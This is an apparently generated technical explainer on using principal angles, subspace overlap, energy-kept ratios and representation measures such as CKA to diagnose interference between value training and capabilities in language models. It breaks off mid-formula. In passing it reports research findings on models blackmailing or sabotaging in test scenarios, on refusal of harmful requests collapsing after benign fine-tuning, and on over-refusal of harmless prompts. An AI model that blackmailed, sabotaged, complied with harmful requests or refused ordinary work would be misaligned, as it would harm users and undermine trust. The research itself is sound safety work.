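# Subspace similarity measures for diagnosing interference between value training and capabilities

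## What is interference between value training and capabilities, and what can be compared to find it?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights first by pre-training the model on a very large body of text, then by fine-tuning it in shorter rounds of further training. They use some rounds to improve capabilities such as mathematics, coding, factual recall or following instructions, and others, called value training, to change what the model refuses, prefers or is disposed to do.

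All of these rounds adjust the same weights, so a change made for one objective can worsen performance on another, which researchers call interference. Value training can lower capability scores, and later capability training can undo the values. The simple way to detect interference is to test the model before and after training. Subspace similarity measures are meant to detect it inside the model, by comparing the directions in which each kind of training moves the weights, or the directions on which each ability depends. Interference looks likely if the two sets of directions coincide and unlikely if they are at right angles. How reliable this inference is depends on what causes the damage.

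### Value training and its costs

Most value training takes one of three forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on people's judgements scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the scoring model.

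In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas in which the assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but did not. On similar test scenarios, which included blackmail and sabotage, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The main text includes only alignment scores, so it doesn't show whether the training made the model worse at mathematics or coding.

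To answer that, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, with about seven billion weights. It scores 64.33 out of 100 on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit instructions. The alignment tax is the drop in such a score that value training causes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it by subtraction:

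alignment tax = score before value training − score after value training

After SFT on 10,000 safety examples, the Qwen model's score on StrongReject, which measures resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.83 to 90.48. Its IFEval score fell to 57.30, a tax of 7.03 points. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed at 34.18, a tax of zero. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it fell from 3.33 to 0.79, a tax of only 2.54 points but three quarters of the original score. Each benchmark gives its own alignment tax, and averaging them can hide the one that matters. The formula uses the pre-trained model as its baseline, whereas these figures use a model that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They therefore measure the capability lost in an extra round of safety training.

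A tax is not inevitable. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A 14-billion-weight model averaged 73.35 on five capability tests before safety training, 68.70 after an existing SFT method, and 73.84 after the paper's proposed method. The paper sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises, so only the signed difference records this small gain. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise finds that the evidence calls for joint measurement of safety and usefulness "rather than an assumption of unavoidable utility loss".

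A lower score also doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. A model that refuses a harmless coding question scores zero on it but may still know the answer. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left out of the safety training harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, their model refused 47.67% of the harmless prompts in three tests of over-refusal, compared with 4.67% for the original model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute only part of the tax to forgetting, which is the drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. They list badly calibrated refusals and unsuitable data among the other causes.

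The opposite problem is safety fragility, the tendency of safe behaviour to weaken under later fine-tuning, even on harmless data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After 200 steps on general instruction data using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and random seed. After the same amount of training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions, the rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%.

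Whether mathematics data is safe to train on also depends on the model. In the same experiments, the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on 100 such problems and rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. The topic of the training data is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training, which is much of the reason for looking inside the model.

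### Weights, gradients and representations

Three kinds of object can be compared. The most direct is the weight update. A model is a stack of layers, each with several matrices of weights, and a weight update is one of these matrices after training minus the same matrix before training. It records what training did, so it exists only after the training has been run.

Gradients are available before training changes the weights. A loss measures how poorly a model does on a set of examples, and its gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights against the gradient. Researchers can compute one gradient on safety examples and another on, say, coding examples, and compare the two. In DPO experiments, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 200 examples per capability were enough for a useful estimate.

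The third object is the representation, the vector of activations that a layer produces for an input. Representations depend on the prompt and on the position in the text where they are read, and these choices can change the result. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the original models' representations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classes stayed as far apart as before in nearly every version. At the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, a loss that measuring only at the request would have missed.

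### Directions, subspaces and distances

A layer multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix to get an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength called the singular value. In the SVD of a weight update, the pieces with the largest singular values show which directions account for most of the update. These few directions define a subspace, which contains every direction that combining them can produce.

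Projection splits a vector into a part inside a subspace and a remainder at right angles to it. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the first axis gives (3, 0), which keeps 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. Principal angles extend this comparison from single vectors to whole subspaces.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and the resulting weight update has at most 16 directions with non-zero strength. Much of the evidence on interference comes from LoRA, so the number of directions in an update is often a setting the experimenter chose.

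Two other tools concern the model's outputs. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero only when the two models' probabilities are the same, and swapping the models in the formula gives a different value, here 0.31.

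The Fisher information matrix, F, relates that distance to the weights by measuring how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's outputs. For a small weight change d, the KL divergence is approximately ½ dᵀFd, where d is a column of numbers and dᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. A small change has little effect on the model's behaviour in directions where F is near zero, and a much larger effect where F is large.

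### What a diagnosis must estimate

Write L for the loss on some capability, g for its gradient at the current weights and d for the update that value training makes, with all the weights strung out into one long vector. For small updates, calculus gives

change in capability loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The first term multiplies each weight's change by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and adds the results. The second corrects for how the slopes change as the weights move. The curvature matrix H (the Hessian) gives the rate of that change. A positive total means the capability got worse.

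A model with two weights shows what this implies. Let g = (0.5, 0), so that at the current weights the loss slopes along the first weight and is flat along the second. Let the curvature be 1 along the first and 20 along the second, with no interaction between them.

| Update d | g·d | ½ dᵀHd | Change in capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| (−0.2, 0) | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
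| (−1.2, 0) | −0.60 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The updates (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) span the same subspace, but the first damages the capability and the second improves it. Stretching the helpful update to (−1.2, 0) makes it harmful because it overshoots the minimum of the capability loss. The update (0, 0.2) does the most damage, even though it is orthogonal to the capability gradient. Halving that update cuts its damage to a quarter. If the curvature along the second weight were 1 instead of 20, the damage from (0, 0.2) would be 0.02 instead of 0.40.

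So the effect on capabilities depends on the update's direction, sign and size, and on the curvature of the loss along that direction. A score that only compares subspaces captures direction but not sign, size or curvature. It might still predict damage well if updates in a given setting tend to have similar sizes and signs, but that needs experimental evidence because the geometry doesn't guarantee it.

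Comparing gradients fits the same formula. One step of value training moves the weights by d = −ηv, where v is the gradient of the value-training loss and η (eta) is the step size, so the first term becomes −η g·v. The capability loss falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes g·v positive, and rises if they conflict. Sun, Liu and colleagues derive this term as the leading term of the safety tax in a single step. When there are several capabilities to protect, each has its own gradient, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues take the subspace that those gradients span. An update at right angles to this subspace has a first term of zero for every capability, but the curvature term remains.

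For safety fragility, L is instead the loss on safe behaviour, and d is the update from later capability training. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model is already optimal on the safety examples. Under that assumption the slope is zero, the curvature matrix equals the Fisher information F, and L rises by about ½ dᵀFd. Real models are at best near such an optimum, so a first-order term may remain. Still, the assumption shows how this problem differs from the first, because the amount by which a well-trained behaviour degrades may depend almost entirely on curvature, which a comparison of gradients leaves out.

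These quantities can't be estimated exactly in practice. For a model with eight billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries. The gradient and curvature also change during training, so an expansion around the starting point becomes less accurate over a long run. L is itself a substitute for benchmark scores, most of which don't have usable gradients. Every practical measure therefore simplifies something. Some keep only directions, the Fisher-based Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues keeps a compressed version of the curvature, and KL divergence compares outputs instead of weights.

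### Which values the experiments measure

Most experiments on interference use refusal or harmlessness as a stand-in for broader values, such as honesty or concern for others, because a refusal is easy to elicit and score. These experiments mainly use small open-weight models. The training methods available to outside researchers also encourage this narrow focus. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open post-training as still aiming only at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained eleven personas, including a loving one and a malevolent one, into three small models and report little or no effect on common capability benchmarks.

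There are hints that other values are fragile too, though in a different pattern. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model further trained on texts expressing compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English test items about animal welfare. SFT on general helpfulness data cut the score to 35.7%. SFT on coding data instead gave 65.2%, and the difference from the starting score could well be chance. With 30 items and one model as judge, the size of the effect is uncertain, though the gap between the two kinds of data is large.

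*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure a wider range of values. Chen and Shen took 56 values, which Shalom Schwartz's theory sorts into ten groups such as security, power and hedonism, and built 29,568 items that each pair a social scenario with an action. Four models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention that pushed one target value up or down. For each pair of groups, Chen and Shen computed how strongly the shifts in ratings correlated across items, then combined the correlations into one score. This score, their "tax", measures how much values shift together. It doesn't measure capabilities, so it is different from the alignment tax.

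Chen and Shen conclude that interventions with similar effects on the target can disturb the other values to very different degrees. Their numbers support this only weakly. When they steered the models by prompts, the combined score stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, while the change in the target value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. Under their formula, excluding each group's correlation with itself, a score of 0.11 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two groups. The comparison of training methods is also unsettled, because they report a higher gain on the target value for SFT, but the listed checkpoints show at most 0.029 for SFT and 0.125 for DPO. Only one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned. The other three were steered only by prompts, which don't change the weights, so they have no weight updates to compare.

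## How do principal angles and subspace overlap scores work?

Suppose safety training and mathematics training start from the same model, and each produces a weight update for the same layer. SVD ranks each update's directions by strength. Principal angles compare the subspaces spanned by the leading directions, regardless of which vectors describe those subspaces. Comparing the directions rank by rank can miss overlap: if both updates have the same two leading directions in opposite order, the directions at each rank are at right angles, even though both pairs span the same plane.

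LoRA makes the problem worse because its two thin matrices, B and A, are not unique. As *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product BA for any invertible matrix R. Two training runs can therefore end with different factors but identical updates, so the cosine between their B matrices is a poor measure of how similar the updates are. The columns of BR, however, span the same subspace as the columns of B.

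The comparison can use either the output directions or the input directions of the two updates. These can give different results, since two updates may change the same outputs in response to unrelated inputs.

### From two updates to a list of angles

Camille Jordan introduced principal angles in 1875, and Harold Hotelling brought them into statistics in 1936 as canonical correlations. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle (θ₂, θ₃, and so on) is the smallest angle between two new unit vectors, each at right angles to the vectors already chosen from the same subspace. Subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ have min(k₁, k₂) principal angles, each between 0° and 90°.

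Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, turned this search into a short calculation:

1. Put the top k₁ output directions of the safety update side by side as the columns of a matrix Q₁, and the top k₂ output directions of the mathematics update as the columns of Q₂. SVD supplies directions of length one at right angles to each other, so each matrix is an orthonormal basis.
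2. Multiply to get Q₁ᵀQ₂, a small table of dot products with k₁ rows and k₂ columns.
3. Take the singular values of that table. They are the cosines of the principal angles, so θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The calculation works because every unit vector in the safety subspace has the form Q₁y, and every unit vector in the mathematics subspace has the form Q₂z, where y and z are unit vectors. The dot product of Q₁y and Q₂z is yᵀ(Q₁ᵀQ₂)z. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of Q₁ᵀQ₂, which is the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces. Repeating the search among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen in each subspace gives the other singular values in decreasing order.

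For two rank-16 LoRA updates, the table has only 16 rows and 16 columns. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) computes the bases from the thin LoRA matrices without building the full update, so the method takes little compute even for a large model.

Rounding can make a computed singular value slightly larger than 1, where arccos is undefined, so *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) clamps the values before taking the arccos. Rounding can also turn very small angles into zero. The cosine of 0.0001 radians is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed angle is zero. Björck and Golub recommend computing such angles from their sines, which are the singular values of (I − Q₁Q₁ᵀ)Q₂, where Q₂ spans the smaller subspace and I is the identity matrix.

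Weak directions are a bigger practical problem because they make the angles sensitive to small errors. Björck and Golub show that a small relative error in a matrix can shift the angles by roughly that error times the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. If the weakest direction kept is a thousand times weaker than the strongest, a 0.1% change in the update can leave an angle undetermined.

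Keeping too many directions can also make the comparison uninformative. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) notes that any two square matrices of full rank span the whole space, so the distance between their subspaces is zero whatever the matrices contain. Jin and colleagues' method keeps every singular vector, so it would return only zeros for such matrices. Full fine-tuning can easily produce full-rank updates, so the analyst has to choose how many directions to keep.

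### Two pairs of planes

A list of 64 angles per layer is hard to read, so researchers condense it into one number. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, collect nine distances that do this. They also state a theorem that any distance unchanged by rotating both subspaces together must be a function of the principal angles. The distances therefore differ only in how they condense the same list, but that difference can reverse a conclusion.

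Suppose a capability uses the plane through e₁ and e₂ in a space with four perpendicular axes, e₁ to e₄. In pair A, value training uses the plane through e₁ and e₃. The two planes share the e₁ axis, and e₃ is perpendicular to the capability's plane. The matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 90°.

In pair B, value training uses the plane spanned by (e₁ + e₃)/√2 and (e₂ + e₄)/√2. Q₁ᵀQ₂ has 0.707 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so both principal angles are 45°.

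| Summary | Formula | Pair A (0°, 90°) | Pair B (45°, 45°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | θ₁ | 0° | 45° |
| Largest angle | θₖ | 90° | 45° |
| Geodesic (Grassmann) distance | √(Σ θᵢ²) | 1.571 | 1.111 |
| Chordal distance | √(Σ sin²θᵢ) | 1 | 1 |
| Product of squared cosines | Π cos²θᵢ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Subspace overlap | (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest angle shows whether the subspaces share a direction, so it is the relevant measure when the concern is that even one shared direction could cause interference. By this measure, pair A is the dangerous pair, because value training along e₁ would act entirely along a direction that the capability uses.

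The largest angle shows whether value training has any direction orthogonal to the capability's plane. In pair A, e₃ is such a direction. Pair B is worse by this standard because it has none, and exactly half the squared length of any update in value training's plane lies in the capability's plane.

Geodesic distance is the length, in radians, of the shortest rotation that carries one subspace onto the other. It puts the planes of pair A further apart, which suggests less interference there. Chordal distance uses the sine of each angle. Because the sine flattens out near 90°, one very large angle adds relatively less, and the two pairs have equal distances. Their subspace overlap scores must also be equal, since the squared sine and squared cosine of each angle add up to one. If the overlap score is read as a forecast, half of a typical value-training update would fall on the capability's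 plane in either case.

When we project a patch of area one from one plane onto the other, the product of squared cosines is the squared area of the projection. In pair A the patch collapses to a line, so the product is zero and the planes count as completely dissimilar, even though they share a direction. For subspaces with many dimensions, the raw product is almost useless, since 64 angles of 45° give about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

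The names of these distances are not standard, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula. Ye and Lim use "projection distance" for the sine of the largest angle, whereas the original LoRA paper uses "Projection Metric" for what the table calls chordal distance. Ye and Lim list "spectral distance" as 2 sin(θₖ/2), which ranks pairs in the same order as the largest angle does, but they note that some authors use the same name for the sine of the *smallest* angle.

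In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) fit a linear model to one task until it makes no errors, then to a second task without revisiting the first. They assume that some single solution solves both. For directions at an angle θ, the loss on the first task can rise to at most cos²θ sin²θ, on a scale where an untrained model's loss is at most 1. This bound is zero at 0° and 90°, and peaks at 0.25 at 45°. If the planes in the example are the directions that each task's data occupy, pair A causes no forgetting and pair B can cause the most possible, even though both pairs have an overlap of 0.5.

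Pair A is harmless here only because of the assumption that one solution solves both tasks. The two tasks then need the same weights along the shared line e₁, so training on the later task undoes nothing there. But value training and a capability may need opposite changes along e₁, and the damage then occurs along that line. None of the formulas in the table reflects this difference in sign.

### Subspaces of different sizes

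Safety training might concentrate its changes in 64 directions of a layer while mathematics training spreads its changes over 256. Ye and Lim extend the distances to subspaces of different dimensions. They define the distance in two ways, from the small subspace to the nearest subspace of its own size inside the large one, and from the large subspace to the nearest one of its own size that contains the small one. They prove that the two distances are always equal, so the formulas in the table carry over unchanged, with the sums running over the 64 angles between the subspaces.

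Under this definition, the distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other. This is usually sensible for interference, because if a safety update lies wholly inside the subspace the model uses for mathematics, the whole update overlaps with mathematics, even if the model also uses many other directions for mathematics.

However, the result isn't a true distance between subspaces. Two lines at right angles both lie in the plane through them, so each is at distance zero from the plane, yet they are as far from each other as lines can be. A clustering method that relies on the triangle inequality could give wrong results with these scores.

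Ye and Lim repair this by counting every missing angle as 90°. The chordal version becomes

√(|k₁ − k₂| + Σ sin²θᵢ)

For a 64-dimensional subspace inside a 256-dimensional one, this gives √192, or about 13.9, whereas the earlier definition gives zero. The corrected version is suitable for testing whether two updates span the same subspace, while the uncorrected one is better suited to testing whether one update's subspace lies within the other's.

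### Overlap scores in published work

Most recent papers on language models report a similarity score instead of a distance. The usual one is the normalised overlap,

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the table of dot products. This sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the score is the average squared cosine, and the analyst doesn't need to compute the individual angles at all. It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 when the larger contains the smaller.

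*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, applied this score to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The paper compared two updates trained on the same task, one of rank 8 and one of rank 64, by computing the overlap of the top i input directions of the first with the top j of the second for many values of i and j. The updates shared a one-dimensional subspace with an overlap above 0.5, while the remaining directions had little in common, a pattern that a single score for all the directions would have hidden. The paper concluded that the leading directions were the useful ones and that the others might be mostly noise from training.

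The appendix of that paper has a misplaced bracket in its formula relating the overlap to chordal distance d. For p principal angles, the overlap is 1 − d²/p, not (1 − d²)/p as printed. For Pair A, where d = 1 and p = 2, the correct formula gives 0.5, while the printed one gives 0.

Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO) uses the same formula but a different rule for choosing how many directions to compare. For each update, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fewest leading directions that together account for a fixed fraction η (eta) of the update's squared size. Updates spread across many directions therefore contribute larger subspaces than updates concentrated in a few.

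The choice of η can change the MSO substantially. Suppose that in pair A the value-training update has strength 3 along e₁ and 1 along e₃, while the capability's update is equally strong along e₁ and e₂. The direction e₁ then accounts for 90% of the value-training update's total squared strength. With η = 0.9, only e₁ is kept from that update, and the MSO is 1 because e₁ lies in the capability's plane. With η = 0.95, both e₁ and e₃ are kept, and the MSO is 0.5.

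Other authors, including Pulici and colleagues, report the square root of the overlap. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how similar two fine-tuning tasks are, with the formula ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖/√r for two updates of rank r. Both pairs of planes score 0.707 on this measure instead of 0.5. Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking of pairs, but it makes the scores larger, and small overlaps grow the most proportionally. An overlap of 0.01, for example, becomes 0.1. Scores from different papers are comparable only if both papers use the same form.

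### The energy-kept ratio

Overlap gives each direction in a subspace the same importance, even if the update barely moves the weights along some of them. The energy-kept ratio corrects for this. Ponkshe and colleagues take the projection P onto the leading output directions of an alignment or safety update, apply it to a later update Δ, and compute

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Let sᵢ be the i-th singular value of Δ and cᵢ the cosine of the angle between its i-th output direction and the subspace. The ratio then equals Σ sᵢ²cᵢ² / Σ sᵢ², which is the average of cᵢ² weighted by sᵢ², so stronger directions count for more. If the nonzero singular values are all equal and the rank of Δ is no greater than the dimension of the subspace, the ratio equals the normalised overlap.

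In pair A, a value-training update with strength 3 along e₁ and 1 along e₃ keeps 90% of its energy when projected onto the capability's plane. With the strengths reversed, it keeps 10%. In pair B, an update keeps 50% whatever its strengths. The two pairs have the same overlap, but in pair A the energy kept depends on how the update's strength is divided between the two directions.

The ratio also depends on which update is projected onto which subspace. The pair A update with strength 3 along e₁ keeps 90%. Suppose the capability's update has strength 1 along e₁ and 3 along e₂. Projecting that update onto the value-training plane keeps only 10%. To test whether value training disturbs a capability, one would project the value-training update. To test safety fragility, one would project the later capability update, as Ponkshe and colleagues do. Like the overlap scores, the ratio ignores the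 update's total size.

### How much overlap chance produces

An overlap score needs a random baseline, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the dimension of the surrounding space. Two random planes have an average overlap of 0.5 in four dimensions, but only 0.0005 in 4,096 dimensions, a common layer width for models with eight billion weights. The principal angles between two planes don't change when the surrounding space gets bigger, so the score alone doesn't show whether an overlap of 0.5 is more than chance.

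The baseline follows from a symmetry argument. Write P₁ = Q₁Q₁ᵀ and P₂ = Q₂Q₂ᵀ for the projections onto the two subspaces. The sum of the squared cosines equals the trace of P₁P₂, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hold P₁ fixed and choose the other subspace at random, with every orientation equally likely. The average of P₂ can't favour any direction, so it must be a multiple cI of the identity matrix. A projection onto k₂ dimensions always has trace k₂, while cI has trace cd in a space of d dimensions, which means that c = k₂/d. Therefore

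average of trace(P₁P₂) = trace(P₁) × k₂/d = k₁k₂/d

Dividing by min(k₁, k₂) gives the expected overlap:

random baseline = max(k₁, k₂) / d

For d = 4,096 with subspaces of 64 and 256 dimensions, the squared cosines sum to 4 on average if at least one of the subspaces is random, so the chance baseline for the overlap score is 4/64, or 0.0625. The baseline depends on the dimension of the larger subspace, so adding directions to that subspace raises the expected score even if they are pure noise. An overlap of 0.10 between these two subspaces is 1.6 times chance, whereas an overlap of 0.05 between two 16-dimensional subspaces is nearly 13 times chance.

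The overlap between random subspaces stays very close to its average. For subspaces of 64 and 256 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so a measured overlap of 0.07 would be small but clearly above chance. By random-matrix theory, nearly all the principal angles between such random subspaces range from about 68° to 83°. Finding no principal angle below 68° is therefore consistent with chance and isn't evidence that value training and a capability occupy separate regions.

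Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular because the space has many directions at right angles to any given one. If we rotate the axes so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second, random unit vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add to 1, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical cosine has size 1/√d. This is 0.5 (an angle of 60°) in four dimensions and 1/64 (89.1°) in 4,096 dimensions. For 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices flattened into vectors, it is about 0.0002.

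Subspaces are therefore nearly orthogonal by default, even if training does nothing to separate them. An overlap clearly *below* the baseline would be evidence that more than chance separates the two kinds of training. Such an overlap is at least possible to detect when the baseline is 0.0625, but the baseline for low-rank updates is so close to zero that there is little room below it.

The energy-kept ratio has its own baseline, since projecting onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps k/d of an update's energy on average. This baseline rises linearly with k. Ponkshe and colleagues found a linear rise for both mathematics updates and harmful ones, and it was much the same whether they projected onto the leading directions of the alignment update, a random selection of its directions or a fully random subspace.

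A tiny ratio can also be far above chance. *LoRA* projected one of GPT-3's weight matrices onto the top four directions of its LoRA update, on both the input and output sides. The size of the matrix (the square root of its summed squared entries) fell from 61.95 to 0.32, so it kept about 0.003% of its energy (the size squared). Random directions left a size of 0.02, as theory predicts, because projecting onto four random directions on both sides should multiply the size by about 4/12,288, where 12,288 is the width of GPT-3's layers. The update's top directions therefore kept about 250 times as much energy as random ones.

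The baseline can differ between matrices of the same model. Pulici and colleagues trained 150 rank-8 LoRA updates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a single Wikipedia article. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not value training. The model's matrices have output dimensions of 1,024, 4,096 and 14,336, which give baselines of 0.088, 0.044 and 0.024 respectively for the square-root score. The updates scored 0.155, about three times the average baseline of 0.051 over all matrices. For a single matrix, three times chance on the square-root scale would be about nine times chance on the usual scale.

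A model's setup can create or remove overlap regardless of what the model learned, so uniformly random subspaces are not always the right comparison. For this reason, Magakyan and colleagues compare only the output directions of their LoRA updates. The matrix A, which determines the input directions, tends to stay close to its random starting values, so updates that begin from the same A would look similar on the input side even if their tasks were unrelated.

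Different starting weights have the opposite effect. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) located the subspaces that BERT, an earlier language model, uses for nine linguistic tasks. The angles between models trained on the same data from different random starting weights consistently exceeded 80°. Models with the same starting weights but slightly different data were about 60° apart. Independently initialised models have no common set of axes, so angles near 90° between them don't mean that they learned different things. Comparing the subspaces of value training and capability training therefore makes sense only if both start from the same model.

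Pulici and colleagues calculate the expected cosine between two whole LoRA updates that receive exactly the same gradient but start from different random A matrices, assuming those matrices stay near their starting values. Each update is then roughly the gradient projected onto its own random r-dimensional subspace of the inputs. By the same averaging argument as above, the cosine is about r/d, or 0.0018 on average across the matrices of their model, so two LoRA updates can be almost perfectly orthogonal even when they learn the same thing. The cosine they measured between updates for different articles was higher, at 0.0066, because training had moved the A matrices towards shared input directions.

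## How are two sets of representations compared, and which comparisons track behaviour?

A weight update shows where training moved the weights, but the same update can change a layer's activations a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another. Comparing representations takes this into account. A researcher runs the same n prompts through two models and records one layer's activations at a fixed token position in two tables, X and Y, one for each model. Each table has one row per prompt and one column per neuron. Most measures first centre the tables by subtracting each column's average.

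Independently initialised models have no common set of axes, so comparing their tables neuron by neuron would be meaningless. Measures therefore ignore certain transformations, meaning that applying one to a table leaves the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges these transformations in a hierarchy. Reorderings of the neurons are among the narrowest classes. Orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) include every reordering and preserve all distances between prompts. Invertible linear maps can also stretch and shear the table, so they generally preserve neither distances nor angles. A measure that ignores more transformations is easier to apply to unrelated models, but it misses more real changes.

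### CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), Hotelling's version of principal angles, compares the column spaces of X and Y, the sets of all patterns over the prompts that weighted sums of neurons can produce. The cosine of each angle is the correlation ρᵢ between a weighted sum of X's neurons, Xwᵢ, and a weighted sum of Y's neurons, Yvᵢ. A common summary is the mean,

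mean CCA = (1/p) Σ ρᵢ

where p is the number of neurons in X. An invertible linear map of the neurons leaves the column space unchanged, so CCA ignores all such maps.

This property makes CCA uninformative for many language-model experiments. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that no measure with this property can give meaningful results when the representation has more dimensions than there are data points. With 300 prompts and 4,096 neurons, each centred table will normally span all 299 available dimensions, so all 299 correlations equal 1, whatever the two models have learned. A variant, SVCCA, reduces the problem by keeping only the strongest directions of each table before running CCA.

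Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th pattern Xwᵢ scaled to length one, and xⱼ is the column of X for neuron j. A correlation gets more weight if X's neurons follow its pattern strongly. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two models can change the score. Invertible linear maps of Y still leave PWCCA unchanged, but a map that stretches X can change the weights.

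Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, works with the similarities between prompts. In the linear version, XXᵀ is an n × n table with the dot product of every pair of prompts in the first model, and YYᵀ is the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

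The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA doesn't change under orthogonal transformations such as rotations, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ when R is orthogonal. It also doesn't change when a whole table is multiplied by one number, because that number cancels. CKA runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the closest match.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance finds the rotation or reflection that best fits one table to the other and measures what is left:

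min over R of ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The starred bars denote the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. If both tables are first scaled to size one, the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2 and is unchanged by the same transformations as CKA. A constant shift doesn't affect any of these measures either, because centring removes it.

### Strong and weak directions

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, explain how the measures differ with a simplified case in which X and Y share the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, sᵢ and tᵢ. CKA then becomes

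CKA = Σ sᵢ²tᵢ² / √(Σ sᵢ⁴ · Σ tᵢ⁴)

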